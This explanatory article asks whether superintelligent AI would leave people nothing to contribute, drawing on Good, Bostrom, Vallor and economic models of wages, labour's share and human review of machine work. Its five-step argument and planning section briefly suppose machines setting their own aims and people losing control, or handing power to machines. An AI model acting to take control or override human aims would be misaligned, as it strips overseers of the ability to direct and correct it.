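# Whether superintelligent AI would leave people nothing to contribute, and whether to plan for it

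## What it would mean for human contribution to have no value

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Researchers disagree about whether it is a year away or several decades. Most public debate about it concerns danger, particularly whether people could control it. A separate question is whether anything a person did would still matter if a perfectly obedient AI did everything better. Some people argue that it would not. That view can easily lead to the conclusion that preparing for such a world is pointless, or that nothing else is worth preparing for.

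### The last invention

The British mathematician I. J. Good developed the idea over several years. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he expected that a good enough machine would design a better one, that people would then hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines, and that nobody would need to work. He thought the outcome might be a utopia or the end of the human race, and that what mattered was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

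Three years later, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) went further into what this would do to people. Good expected medicine to make giant strides every month and efficient low-grade robots to cause unemployment, and he thought human scientists "might have to take a back seat". But the robots would still take orders from people, and he wanted there eventually to be only one central machine, controlled by the United Nations. He guessed the date would be 1978.

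In the passage people usually quote, from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good did not see this as a loss. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

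Quotations of the passage sometimes stop before the condition, as one in Gizmodo does, and then it seems to say that human effort will no longer be needed at all. The full passage makes the narrower claim that people will no longer have to invent things but will still have to keep the machine under control, even if they need it to explain how.

### What counts as a contribution

Later definitions keep Good's comparison with small changes. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit with a petition to halt the development of superintelligence, defines it as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (September 2026). Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, gave the same outlet a more demanding description, a machine or cluster of machines smarter than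 all eight billion people together. A machine that outdoes each person individually, but not everyone combined, might still have something to learn from a large group of people.

The petition's wording and Good's cover only intellectual work, so a superintelligence might be unable to mend a roof. The economist Daniel Susskind's definition also includes physical work. In *What will remain for people to do* (2025), he considers machines that perform every economically useful task more productively than people. He calls this artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that others use for something weaker.

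The economist E. Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research thinks superintelligence is collective and has existed for thousands of years, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025). He likens it to a self-regulating system made up of all living things and their environment. He also thinks the usual picture of superintelligence, a machine that takes in information and acts on it alone, leads engineers to build AI badly. In Weyl's sense of the word, people are part of superintelligence and could hardly be superfluous to it, so the worry that they will have nothing to contribute applies to superintelligence in the usual sense.

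A person's contribution is how much better or worse a result is with their involvement than without it. Suppose a machine drafts a contract with four mistakes. If a lawyer reads the draft and the final version has three, she has contributed something, even though she could never have written as good a contract herself. If the final version has five, her contribution is negative.

Whether human contribution has value then depends a good deal on which result one measures. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026), of Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, also defines value as a contribution measured against what would have happened otherwise, but the contribution is to people's lasting capability to flourish. Ruan warns that an economy might produce more goods and services while people's health, agency and trust in one another decline. A nurse, for example, may help patients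 a great deal in coping with their illness without increasing the number the hospital cures.

Full replacement is a scenario in which no human involvement improves any result machines could reach alone. This definition leaves out results that require a person. Susskind distinguishes the outcome of a task from the process that leads to it, and gives the example of the Sistine Chapel, where visitors admire both the ceiling and the fact that a human being painted it. Machines might one day paint a finer ceiling, but they could not alone produce one painted by a person. Full replacement could therefore hold while people still had some things to do that no machine can do for them.

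In a human-input scenario, some human work, judgement or direction still improves results. Direction means setting the aims a machine pursues. Good expected people to keep setting those aims after machines had taken over the work of achieving them.

### Five meanings of "valueless"

Someone who says that people would be valueless beside a superintelligence may have any of the following in mind.

1. Outperformed: the person is worse than the machine at a task.
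2. Unable to earn a living: the person's work earns less than it costs to live.
3. A hindrance: involving the person makes the result worse.
4. Without a say: the person has no power over what happens.
5. Without worth: the person's life does not matter.

These are separate claims, and in ordinary cases one can be true while another is false. They are easy to confuse because they often go together in working life. Someone who does a job badly tends to earn little from it and to lose influence over how colleagues do it.

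Someone a machine outperforms can still improve its work. Suppose a machine translates in a second what takes a translator a morning, and its version is usually better. If she reads its drafts and now and then catches a wrong date, the translations are better with her than without her. If she tends to "correct" sentences that were right, she makes the translations worse, and the client would be better off paying her not to work.

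Whether a person can earn a living is a separate question, because it depends on prices as well as skill. Susskind mentions robots that fold laundry more productively than people do, but cost so much that it makes more sense to employ a cleaner. Conversely, a translator who is better than any machine may be unable to earn a living if her clients accept a worse translation that costs almost nothing. Susskind also warns that the work left for people may pay too little to live on, a possibility that economists study with formal models of wages.

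A patient may know less about her illness than her doctors do, and less still than a good diagnostic machine. Nobody pays her to be a patient, and refusing surgery may well leave her sicker, so on a purely medical measure her involvement can be a hindrance. The surgeon still needs her consent because the body is hers, and a better machine would not change that. Conversely, a slave's labour could make an owner rich, which is a large contribution by any economic measure, but the slave had no say.

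The third case is someone who gardens for pleasure. The shop sells better tomatoes for less than she spends on compost. She earns nothing from gardening and could not live on what she grows. A machine tending the bed in her place would grow more fruit, so her involvement reduces the harvest. None of this gives her a reason to stop, because she does not garden for the tomatoes, and it has even less bearing on the worth of her life.

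Paid work usually does several things for a person at once. Ruan lists some of them, including giving structure to time and providing identity, status, social connection and bargaining power, and so wants economists to distinguish the loss of paid tasks from the loss of roles that people value. A former translator with a generous pension still has an income, but she has lost the tasks and perhaps the role too.

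### Redundancy, shallow and deep

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well. Human labour then becomes obsolete, and society reaches a "post-instrumental" condition in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Bostrom thinks this may apply even to gardening, which looks safe from automation.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom distinguishes two depths of redundancy, according to a review by Matthew Hammerton, a philosopher at Singapore Management University (Hammerton 2024). In shallow redundancy, machines have taken over almost all paid work. Calum Chace, another reviewer, says a few jobs might remain for a time, where customers want the person serving them to be conscious or the job requires someone with moral status. Conscious machines would take those jobs too. Bostrom regards the resulting problem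 as relatively superficial. People would need a culture of leisure, with an education that prepares them for art, sport, nature, games and conversation rather than for employment, and they could live well in it.

Deep redundancy affects leisure as well. In Bostrom's imagined future, people would not need to exercise to become fit, because tiny machines could condition their bodies while they sleep. Nor would they need to study, because an AI could edit knowledge directly into their brains. Chace's list of affected pastimes includes shopping, browsing for antiques and gardening. A gardener who wants vegetables or exercise would have a quicker way to get them. Brain implants might also give her the contentment of an afternoon outdoors, a prospect Bostrom raised with The Independent, and then her only reason to garden would be that she wants to do it herself.

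Even here, Bostrom does not conclude that life would be without worth. He concedes that something would be missing according to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's well-known theory of meaning in life, which requires a person to produce value in the world. He answers that people could still love and appreciate what is good, and would have better opportunities to do so than they have now. They could also enjoy very intense pleasures and take on challenges that an AI had designed for them, which Bostrom calls artificial purpose. Hammerton finds the discussion effective but unfinished, because Bostrom does not defend an account of how to weigh these pleasures against the loss of meaning.

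Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, objects to measuring people by tasks at all. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) recalls asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a machine without empathy, self-reflection or moral intelligence could become "superhuman" merely by solving problems faster. Bengio answered that such systems will beat people at a vast array of tasks. Vallor thinks this answer assumes that a human being is only a versatile machine for completing tasks, and that anyone who accepts the assumption will find the idea of a superhuman machine almost commonplace. She points out that nobody calls aeroplanes or cheetahs superhuman, though both are faster than any runner. In her view, Superman is superhuman because he loves, grieves and doubts as people do, only more so. His strength isn't enough, because a forklift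 can also lift heavy things.

Vallor contrasts measuring people by the tasks they perform with the standards of dignity, justice, autonomy and respect, which labour and human rights movements have defended for a few hundred years and which nobody earns through output. She takes some hope from the philosopher Albert Borgmann's observation that home cooking revived as a cherished practice after the microwave oven made it unnecessary.

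Part of her essay depends on what machines are like, since she holds that present systems have no feelings or awareness. If a machine came to feel and care, her complaint about the word "superhuman" would weaken. Her complaint about judging people by their output would stand however many tasks machines came to do better, because she disputes the inference that people who are outperformed have no worth.

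### The argument in steps

The reasoning that leads from superintelligence to the end of human contribution has five steps.

1. Machines do every task at least as well as any person.
2. Machines do every task more cheaply.
3. Adding people to the machines' work does not improve the result.
4. Machines can set aims, or infer them, without people.
5. So control passes to machines.

In step 1, machines outperform people at every task, physical as well as intellectual. This goes beyond the definition of superintelligence, so anyone who starts from superintelligence must also assume that the machines will design capable robots, as Good did. Step 2 adds costs, including those of energy and compute (the processing capacity on which AI systems run), and is the step that threatens people's livelihoods. Step 3 concerns people and machines working together. It rules out every case in which a weaker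 partner still helps, such as the translator who catches the wrong date. There is full replacement if step 3 holds for every result that machines could reach alone.

Step 4 moves from who does the work to who decides what the machines aim for. A machine that infers its aims tries to learn what people want from their behaviour or writing and then pursues it, so people still supply the aims, though no one consults them. If it sets its own aims instead, it need not consider people at all. Good's picture stops before this step, because in it people give the machines their aim and keep them under control.

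Step 5, the conclusion, can be read as a prediction that people will lose their power once nobody depends on them, or as a recommendation that they should give it up to machines that would govern better, in what some call a handover. On either reading, people end up without a say. None of the five steps is about the worth of anyone's life. To draw a conclusion about that, one has to add that a person's worth comes from what they contribute, an assumption Vallor rejects.

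### Two conclusions for planning

People can draw opposite conclusions about planning from the same five steps. One is that planners may as well ignore full replacement, however likely it is, and prepare for scenarios in which human input counts. Planners choose between actions by the difference they make, and if nothing people do makes a difference under full replacement, every plan does equally well there.

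A more familiar reason for setting the matter aside is that it seems remote. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that today's systems are "nowhere near matching or exceeding the general capabilities of humans", and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects that comprehensively human-level skill will take years, if not decades. Neither was giving advice on planning, but a planner who agrees with them has a reason to deal with more immediate matters first. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, puts superintelligence one to ten years away. Hammerton expects many readers to consider Bostrom's question a low priority for now. Bostrom replies that civilisation seems to be approaching a point where it will have to choose what kind of future it wants, and that it had better not arrive there unprepared.

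The rival conclusion is that these scenarios should dominate every plan, because so much would be lost in them. Tegmark puts the probability that people lose control in the next few decades at well above 50 per cent if the race to build superintelligent robots goes on unchecked. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, adds that keeping control would be alarming too, because a handful of people would command the obedient machines, in the most intense concentration of power in human history. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they planned to introduce a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Such a ban presupposes that people can still decide whether the five steps come true, whereas the case for ignoring the scenario assumes that the steps have already come true.

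## What human work is worth when machines can do every task

Even if machines could do every task better than people and for less than today's wages, a person who accepted low enough pay could still undercut any machine that costs something to run. Economists disagree about how much people would then earn. Some expect pay to fall below the price of food, while others think it could end up well above what people earn today.

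### Comparative advantage

The usual reason for expecting people to keep their jobs is comparative advantage, a principle that the economist David Ricardo used to explain trade between countries. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do by spending time on it, even if they aren't good at it.

Suppose an accelerator, a chip built to run AI, can translate ten pages or produce four engineering designs in an hour, while a person can translate five pages or produce half a design. The machine is faster at both, but in the time it takes to translate a page it could produce 0.4 of a design, whereas the person could produce only 0.1. If she translates for an hour, she frees half an hour of machine time, which yields two more designs, while she could have produced only half a design herself. The machine's owner can therefore pay her anything worth between half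 a design and two designs for the hour, and both will be better off.

This works however much better the machine is, as long as machine time is limited, but it doesn't guarantee that she can live on the pay. If a design sells for 50 cents, she earns between 25 cents and a dollar an hour. Sixteen hours of work would earn her at most $16, which wouldn't cover food and rent if they cost $30 a day. Matthew Barnett makes this objection in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). He points out that a person can always "create" a job by accepting a low enough wage, and that comparative advantage can still leave wages too low to buy enough calories.

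The economics blogger Noah Smith gives a more hopeful example in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He supposes that a gigaflop of compute produces $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor and $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The compute is worth more in engineering, so the human doctor keeps her job even though the AI is five times as good at it. If AI had made society very rich, people might readily pay $2,000 for an appointment.

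Many readers thought Smith was promising good jobs for everyone, and when he republished the essay in 2026 he added that his claim was conditional. The argument works if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. That limit could be compute, which human brains do not run on, but not energy or land, which people also need.

### The wage ceiling

The top of the range in the translation example is a wage ceiling. When a machine can do the same work, no employer will pay a worker more than the price of the compute that would replace her. An hour of the translator's work replaces half an accelerator-hour, so if an accelerator-hour sells for $2, her wage cannot exceed $1 an hour. If that price rises to $20 because people have found more valuable uses for compute, the ceiling rises to $10. Workers whom machines could replace therefore benefit when compute is expensive.

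As long as only compute and labour are scarce, the ceiling falls when machines improve faster at her work than at other work, but a general improvement leaves it unchanged. Suppose a new program does her hour's work in a quarter of an accelerator-hour. If an accelerator-hour still costs $2, the ceiling drops from $1 to 50 cents. But if the same advance also doubles what an accelerator produces in every other task, an accelerator-hour is worth twice as much, its price rises to $4, and the ceiling stays at $1.

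The ceiling does not apply to someone who brings a firm something its machines lack. *Organizing Intelligence*, a 2026 paper on how firms combine people and AI, models firms that will pay a person more than the rental price of a machine if her advantages in the capabilities the firm needs outweigh her disadvantages. Along one path the paper plots, human coordinators move into teams of AI systems as the AI improves and stay employed at falling wages, while other workers leave employment.

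Wages can also be well below the ceiling. In Smith's example, an AI would need a fifth of a gigaflop to replace the doctor's appointment, and that computing power could earn $400 if used for engineering. The ceiling on the doctor's pay is therefore $400, but the appointment is worth only $200 to the patient, so the doctor will not get more than that.

### An economy that runs on compute

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who studies automation, applies this reasoning to a whole economy in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He has sat on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic since May 2025. He assumes that machines will eventually be able to do every kind of useful work with a finite amount of compute, and that the total amount of compute will grow without limit. This includes physical work, which computers would do by controlling machinery, and even therapy. He argues that a tireless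 machine with the skills of the world's best therapists would win over patients who might be expected to insist on a human. In his model, a machine can make up for lacking a human touch by using more compute.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential to growth. Output can increase without limit only if the amount of this work, or the value of an extra unit of it, does too. He suggests energy production, food, shelter, science and keeping order as examples. The economy can grow without supplementary work. The amount of this work can stay fixed while output rises, and its price will not rise without limit. It may include arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support, and the work of judges and academic economists.

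Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, though people can still work alongside them. If people alone did some of it, the amount would stay roughly fixed while everything else grew, and its price would rise until it became worthwhile to move compute there. Restrepo argues that this is consistent with Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, because Ricardo's example requires only one of the two countries to specialise. A country with vastly greater resources, which corresponds to the machines, makes both bread and wine, since people don't want a great deal of one and very little of the other.

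From then on, an hour of human work has the same effect as some fixed amount of extra compute. It frees that amount for use elsewhere. One can therefore convert everyone's work into units of compute and add it to the machines'. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, total output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the stock of compute, H is the compute it would take to reproduce all human work, and A is what one more unit of compute adds to output. Before AGI, more computers could make each worker more productive, as a spreadsheet does for an accountant. Here people and compute simply add up, and further compute no longer raises what a worker produces.

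In a competitive market, workers earn what they add to output, which is A times the compute that would replace them. This amount is the wage ceiling. People doing supplementary work that hasn't been automated earn less than the ceiling, and the work hasn't been automated because their pay is low and the compute is worth more elsewhere. Restrepo thinks much of today's work could survive this way, providing steady jobs with pay still capped by the ceiling.

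Labour's share of income is H / (Q + H). Suppose that all human work equals 1 unit of compute.

| Compute (Q) | Human work (H) | Total | Labour's share | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 | 1% | 1 |

Between the first row and the last, the economy grows fiftyfold and wages do not change. Labour's share falls from 50 to 1 per cent because the owners of compute receive all the growth. If half the workers in the last row stopped working, output would fall from 100 to 99.5. This is why Restrepo says that people would not be missed, whereas today the economy would collapse if half of them stopped working.

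The real share could become far smaller than 1 per cent. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 calculations per second for a human brain, and of up to 10^54 for all the computers people might one day build. Eight billion brains would therefore manage roughly 10^26 to 10^28, a negligible fraction of 10^54. The Fortune article *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 10^18 for all human brains combined, but that is the upper estimate for a single brain.

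Restrepo also considers an economy in which machines do scientific research. Technology then multiplies everything the economy produces, including what an hour of human work adds, so his formula implies that wages rise as technology improves, rather than staying flat. They rise more slowly than output, and labour's share still tends to zero. Smith claims that the value of AI's best uses will increase without limit as AI becomes more abundant. In Restrepo's version without research, the value of a unit of compute settles at a constant, so Smith's rising wages depend on technology continuing to improve.

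### Whether the average worker gains

Restrepo also argues that average wages after AGI will be at least as high as before. If a representative 1 per cent of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things as people used to, they would produce 1 per cent of what the old economy did, enough to pay them their old wages. If they had been adding less than this to the AGI economy, their move would increase total output, which is impossible because a competitive economy already produces as much as it can. The workers must therefore have been adding, and earning, at least their old wages.

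The argument depends on several assumptions.

- Markets are competitive, so production is efficient and workers earn what they add to it.
- Returns to scale are constant, so that 1 per cent of the workers can produce 1 per cent of the old output.
- Compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. The people in the zone do not have to compete with data centres for land or electricity.
- The starting point is an economy with no compute and no automation at all.

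Even if all of these hold, the result is about the average, and some workers may lose a great deal.

The starting point matters most to people working now, who already live in a partly automated economy. In *Discussion*, a commentary on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would benefit from moving from partial to full automation. They note that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

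Restrepo's own account of the transition partly supports this doubt. If compute is the limiting factor, machines take over gradually and total wages rise throughout. If software is the limiting factor, people who do tasks machines can't yet do may earn a large premium because they are scarce, but they lose it as soon as a program can do the last task they are skilled in. A radiologist who lost that premium would find little comfort in still earning more than the average worker did before computers.

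Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, is more optimistic about the present. In his model, AI raises wages unless firms can substitute it for workers far more easily than standard estimates indicate. But those estimates come from economies where machines could do only some of the work, so they are a poor guide to one where machines can do all of it.

Thompson and colleagues also question whether compute will keep growing as it has. The performance of microprocessors per dollar improved by 48 per cent a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8 per cent a year between 2008 and 2013. Without further gains in efficiency, more compute means proportionally more spending. They cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do. It found that people would remain cheaper in many cases for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But Yango cites an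 estimate that American spending on AI compute grew by more than 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025. Slower growth in compute would postpone the fall in labour's share, and if compute stopped growing, the share would settle above zero.

### An essential task that stays human

Labour's share also stays above zero if machines can never do some essential task. In a short preprint, *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) assumes that this is true of some physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that seeing, walking and handling objects, which people do without effort, take far more computation than logic or mathematics. Bara combines physical and cognitive work in a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in which each input receives a fixed share of income however much of it there is. If the share of physical work is one half, labour always receives half of national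 income, no matter how much compute there is. Wages rise with output, since the same workers divide half of a growing total.

Labour's share stays constant because of the formula chosen. If cognitive work could easily substitute for physical work, labour's share would shrink even if machines never learned the physical task. If cognitive work were a very poor substitute, labour's share would grow, but the shortage of workers would hold back the whole economy.

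Restrepo's model already allows some tasks to take more compute than others, which Bara presents as his change. Labour's permanent share comes from making some tasks need infinite compute. Bara shows this with a numerical example in which the amount is very high but finite. In it, physical work takes ten million times as much compute per hour as cognitive work, and the supply of compute grows by about 22 per cent a year. Machines can replace all the cognitive workers after 11.5 years and all the physical workers after about 92. In between, labour's share is about one half. Bara's table puts it at zero in year 100, although by Restrepo's formula it would still be about 17 per cent and falling.

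Even a gap of ten million thus protects physical workers for only about eighty years. An infinite cost is implausible for ordinary physical work, because human bodies already do it with modest energy, and it would be surprising if no machine ever could. It is more plausible where the law or the customer requires a person.

### Workers who train their replacements

Bara and Restrepo take the compute needed for each task as given. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) lets it depend on what workers do. Performing a task leaves a record, and machines improve at the task by training on these records. Each new record helps less than the one before.

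How wages change depends on how easily the product of one task can replace that of another. If this is difficult, as when a hospital needs both scans and surgery, people have to keep doing the tasks that machines are bad at, which produces the data that machines need to learn them. Machines eventually take over almost everything, and wages rise for a while and then level off. If substitution is easy enough, and tasks differ enough in how well machines can learn them, the economy concentrates its machines on a few tasks and leaves others to people. Wages then grow without limit, though labour's share of income still tends to zero, as it does in the first case.

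In this model, workers who do something the economy cannot do without end up being replaced, because that dependence keeps them producing training data. With fixed technology, the same dependence benefits them, a point often offered as reassurance. The happier case also fails if data from each task helps machines with other tasks, directly or through a chain of related ones. Farboodi and colleagues show that full automation then follows however easy substitution is. General-purpose AI models already carry over some of what they learn from one task to another, though researchers dispute how much.

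Automation can nevertheless be very slow. In the version of the model with a fixed stock of machines, the fraction of tasks that people perform declines as a power law. With the value that Farboodi and colleagues use in their simulations for how quickly extra data loses its usefulness, each halving of that fraction eventually takes fifteen times as long as all the time before it. People keep these tasks because machines would do them too inefficiently to be worth the expense. If investors can keep adding machines, however, output grows explosively and automation is complete within a finite time, but wages still stagnate.

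### Land, energy and horses

So far, wages have stagnated at worst, but they can fall a long way if people and machines compete for something that neither can produce. In Barnett's formula, output depends on labour, capital and land. Machines count as additional labour, and the amount of land is fixed. When labour and capital both multiply, each worker has less land to work with, so an extra hour of work adds less to output.

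Wages would fall gradually. Suppose landowners receive 10 per cent of income. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold, wages halve, and if they grow a millionfold, wages fall to a quarter of their original level. Doubling productivity would offset the halving. Barnett expects technological progress to make up for the fall for many years, but not for ever, and wages would decline once progress slowed. Even growth of 1 per cent a year could not continue indefinitely, because over 30,000 years it would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

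Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers died, labour became scarce and pay recovered. Machines that can replace those workers remove this limit. Wages can then fall as low as the cost of running a machine, which may be much less than the cost of feeding a person.

Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. The limits of physics offer little support for the 20-year figure, which depends more on his other argument, that AI workers may multiply faster than the factories, railways and other equipment they would use, leaving too little equipment for each worker. He acknowledges that AI could also speed up building that equipment.

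The usual precedent is horses, whose comparative advantage in pulling things did not save them from the motor car. According to Smith, the problem was that horses needed urban land for stables and people to look after them, and both had become more valuable in other uses. Food was not the problem, because it was getting cheaper. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that people still keep some horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before, and that no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want one.

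Smith thinks energy could become for people what urban land was for horses, because owners of AI might bid up its price until others could not afford fuel or food. He cites British India as a precedent, where growing cash crops is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in the late nineteenth century. He doubts this will happen with AI, for two reasons. The cost of chip factories may limit AI well before energy does. Governments could also restrict the land and energy that data centres use, or tax their owners, provided voters still have the power to make them.

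People also differ from horses in that they can own land. Restrepo concedes that his argument about average wages fails if other resources are scarce, but points out that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still be higher after AGI. A farmer could let a field to a data centre, but a tenant with only his labour to sell would face a lower wage and a higher rent.

According to *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), how much rents rise depends on how people spend the money they save as machine-made goods get cheaper. Suppose each household in a town spends $600 of its $1,000 on such goods and $400 on housing. If the goods become so cheap that it needs to spend only $200 on them, it has $800 left for housing. Rents could then double, with the increase going to whoever owns the housing, without anyone getting more room. If people buy so many more goods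 that they still spend $600 on them, rents stay the same.

### Customers who want a person

Some products and services are worth more because a person provides them. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector. He expects workers to move into it as machines take over the rest, much as 40 per cent of American workers once moved from farms to factories and offices. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people are naturally scarce, so whatever requires their involvement will stay scarce when other things become plentiful.

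This would give labour the kind of lasting share of income that Bara describes, but for a better reason. A machine cannot provide a service performed by a human, however much compute it uses. In the last row of the table above, workers earned 1 out of a total of 100. If customers always spent a tenth of their income on human services, workers would earn 10, and their pay would keep rising with total income.

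The effect depends on spending rising as fast as income. Thompson and colleagues point out that as people become richer, they spend a larger share of their income on things like health care, education and entertainment, which Restrepo's assumption of constant returns rules out. They give sport as an example of work that compute could hardly replace, because spectators come to see humans struggle. But even if richer people want more health care, they may not want it from human nurses.

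Restrepo replies, in the slides for *We Won't be Missed*, that human artists and athletes compete with AI-generated entertainment, and that what people value for cultural reasons varies from place to place. Restrepo's example is Tom Brady, the American football star, who would have been poor in Colombia. Even an art form that everyone valued without limit would pay growing wages to only a few people. This is convincing for anything that millions can watch at once, but less so for hairdressers or carers, who can each serve only a handful of people a day, so growing demand would employ more of them.

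### When the value falls to zero

The models differ over wages much more than over labour's share.

| Assumption | Wages in the long run | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|
| Only compute and labour are scarce (Restrepo) | Level off | Tends to zero |
| The same, but machines also improve technology (Restrepo) | Rise | Tends to zero |
| Machines learn every task from workers' data (Farboodi and colleagues) | Level off | Tends to zero |
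| Land is fixed and technology stops improving (Epoch AI) | Fall to the cost of running a machine | Tends to zero |
| Machines can never do one essential task (Bara) | Rise | Stays fixed |
| Customers spend a fixed part of their income on human services | Rise | Stays fixed |

Even if the share tends to zero, any of the outcomes for wages could still happen, from rising pay to pay that nobody could live on. None of these assumptions makes human work worth exactly nothing. That would require one of two further things to be true.

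One is that compute is no longer scarce. If people had everything they wanted from machines, an extra accelerator-hour would be worth nothing, and so would the hour of human work that saved it. Smith denies this can happen, because he expects new wants to absorb any amount of AI. Thompson and colleagues list satiation among the things Restrepo's model leaves out. If it did happen, people with access to the machines would not need a wage, but anyone without access would have nothing to offer in exchange for access.

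The other is that employing a person costs more than her work is worth. In Restrepo's model, and in the translation example, an hour of human work frees some compute and uses no other resources. Suppose instead that the translator saves her employer $1 of compute, but her desk and the time spent checking her pages cost $1.50. He would not hire her even if she worked for free. Comparative advantage does not help her, because the trade no longer produces a gain to divide. Horses were in the same position once their stabling and care cost more than their pulling was worth. Whether people end up there too depends largely on how often they improve a machine's work and how often they spoil it.

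## Whether a person improves the work of a better machine

A person who reviews a machine's work improves it only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. Suppose a machine reads 100 medical scans and gets 95 right. A reviewer who fixes 2 of its 5 errors but overturns 5 of its right answers leaves 92 correct, which is worse than the machine alone. Another reviewer who fixes 4 errors and overturns 1 right answer leaves 98 correct. A reviewer can improve the results even if she reads scans less accurately than the machine on her own, as long as she can usually tell where it has gone wrong.

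### The reviewer's condition

In general, a reviewer improves the results if

f × (1 − a) > r × a

where a is the fraction of cases the machine gets right, f is the fraction of its errors that she fixes, and r is the fraction of its right answers that she overturns. Put another way, f / r has to be greater than a / (1 − a). If the machine is right 95 per cent of the time, she must be more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, she must be more than 99 times as likely.

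The better of the two reviewers fixes 80 per cent of the machine's errors and overturns about 1 per cent of its right answers. If she keeps to those rates as the hospital buys better machines, the results over 10,000 scans would be as follows.

| Machine's accuracy | Errors she fixes | Right answers she overturns | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 100 | +300 |
| 99% | 80 | 104 | −24 |
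| 99.9% | 8 | 105 | −97 |

She is equally good at her job in every row, but from the second row on she does more harm than good, because the machine makes fewer errors for her to fix and gives more right answers that she can spoil.

Mistakes are seldom equally bad, but the count treats them as if they were. If each error the weaker reviewer fixes is a missed tumour, and each right answer she overturns leads only to an unnecessary second scan, the hospital may want to keep her even though 92 answers end up correct instead of 95.

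She also does not have to review everything. Suppose the machine flags the 10 scans on which its confidence scores are lowest, and these include 4 of its 5 errors. The other 6 are right, so a reviewer improves the total if she is more than one and a half times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The weaker reviewer would fix 1.6 errors on average and spoil 0.3 right answers, which raises the total from 95 to about 96.3. This assumes that she does as well on difficult scans as on easy ones, which is optimistic, but she could do much worse and still raise the total.

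### Chess teams

Chess players have had longer than most people to learn what they can add to a machine that outplays them. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. Kasparov had recently beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. The match with computers ended 3–3, and Kasparov thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

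In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers to enter. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. The amateurs were good at deciding which positions to examine more deeply and which program to trust when the programs disagreed. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with computers could matter more than chess skill.

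Since then, chess programs have become so accurate that someone who overrules one is much more likely to make the move worse than to improve it. Correspondence chess still allows players to use programs, and at the top level nearly every game is a draw. Players can choose openings and decide where to use computing time, but these choices rarely change the result.

Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, and programs can practise by playing themselves millions of times. Few other kinds of work are like that, so people may be able to help a better machine for longer in those than they could in chess.

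### Experiments on human-AI teams

Researchers have tested human-AI teams on many other tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, by 0.23 standard deviations.

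The average combines gains and losses. Teams did better than either the person or the AI alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, so most of these experiments tested people in the reviewer's position.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI was 73 per cent accurate at each of two tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 per cent accurate alone and 69 per cent accurate with the AI. When identifying birds in photographs, they were 81 per cent accurate alone and 90 per cent accurate with the AI. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task can also judge when to trust the AI. People judging the reviews were not much better than chance, so they had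 little basis for overruling it.

The results also depended on the kind of task. Teams did worse than the better partner alone when choosing from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), but slightly better when creating something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), although the second result is based on only 34 measurements and could be chance. An artist may have a good idea for a picture while the AI fills in the routine detail, so each does what it is better at.

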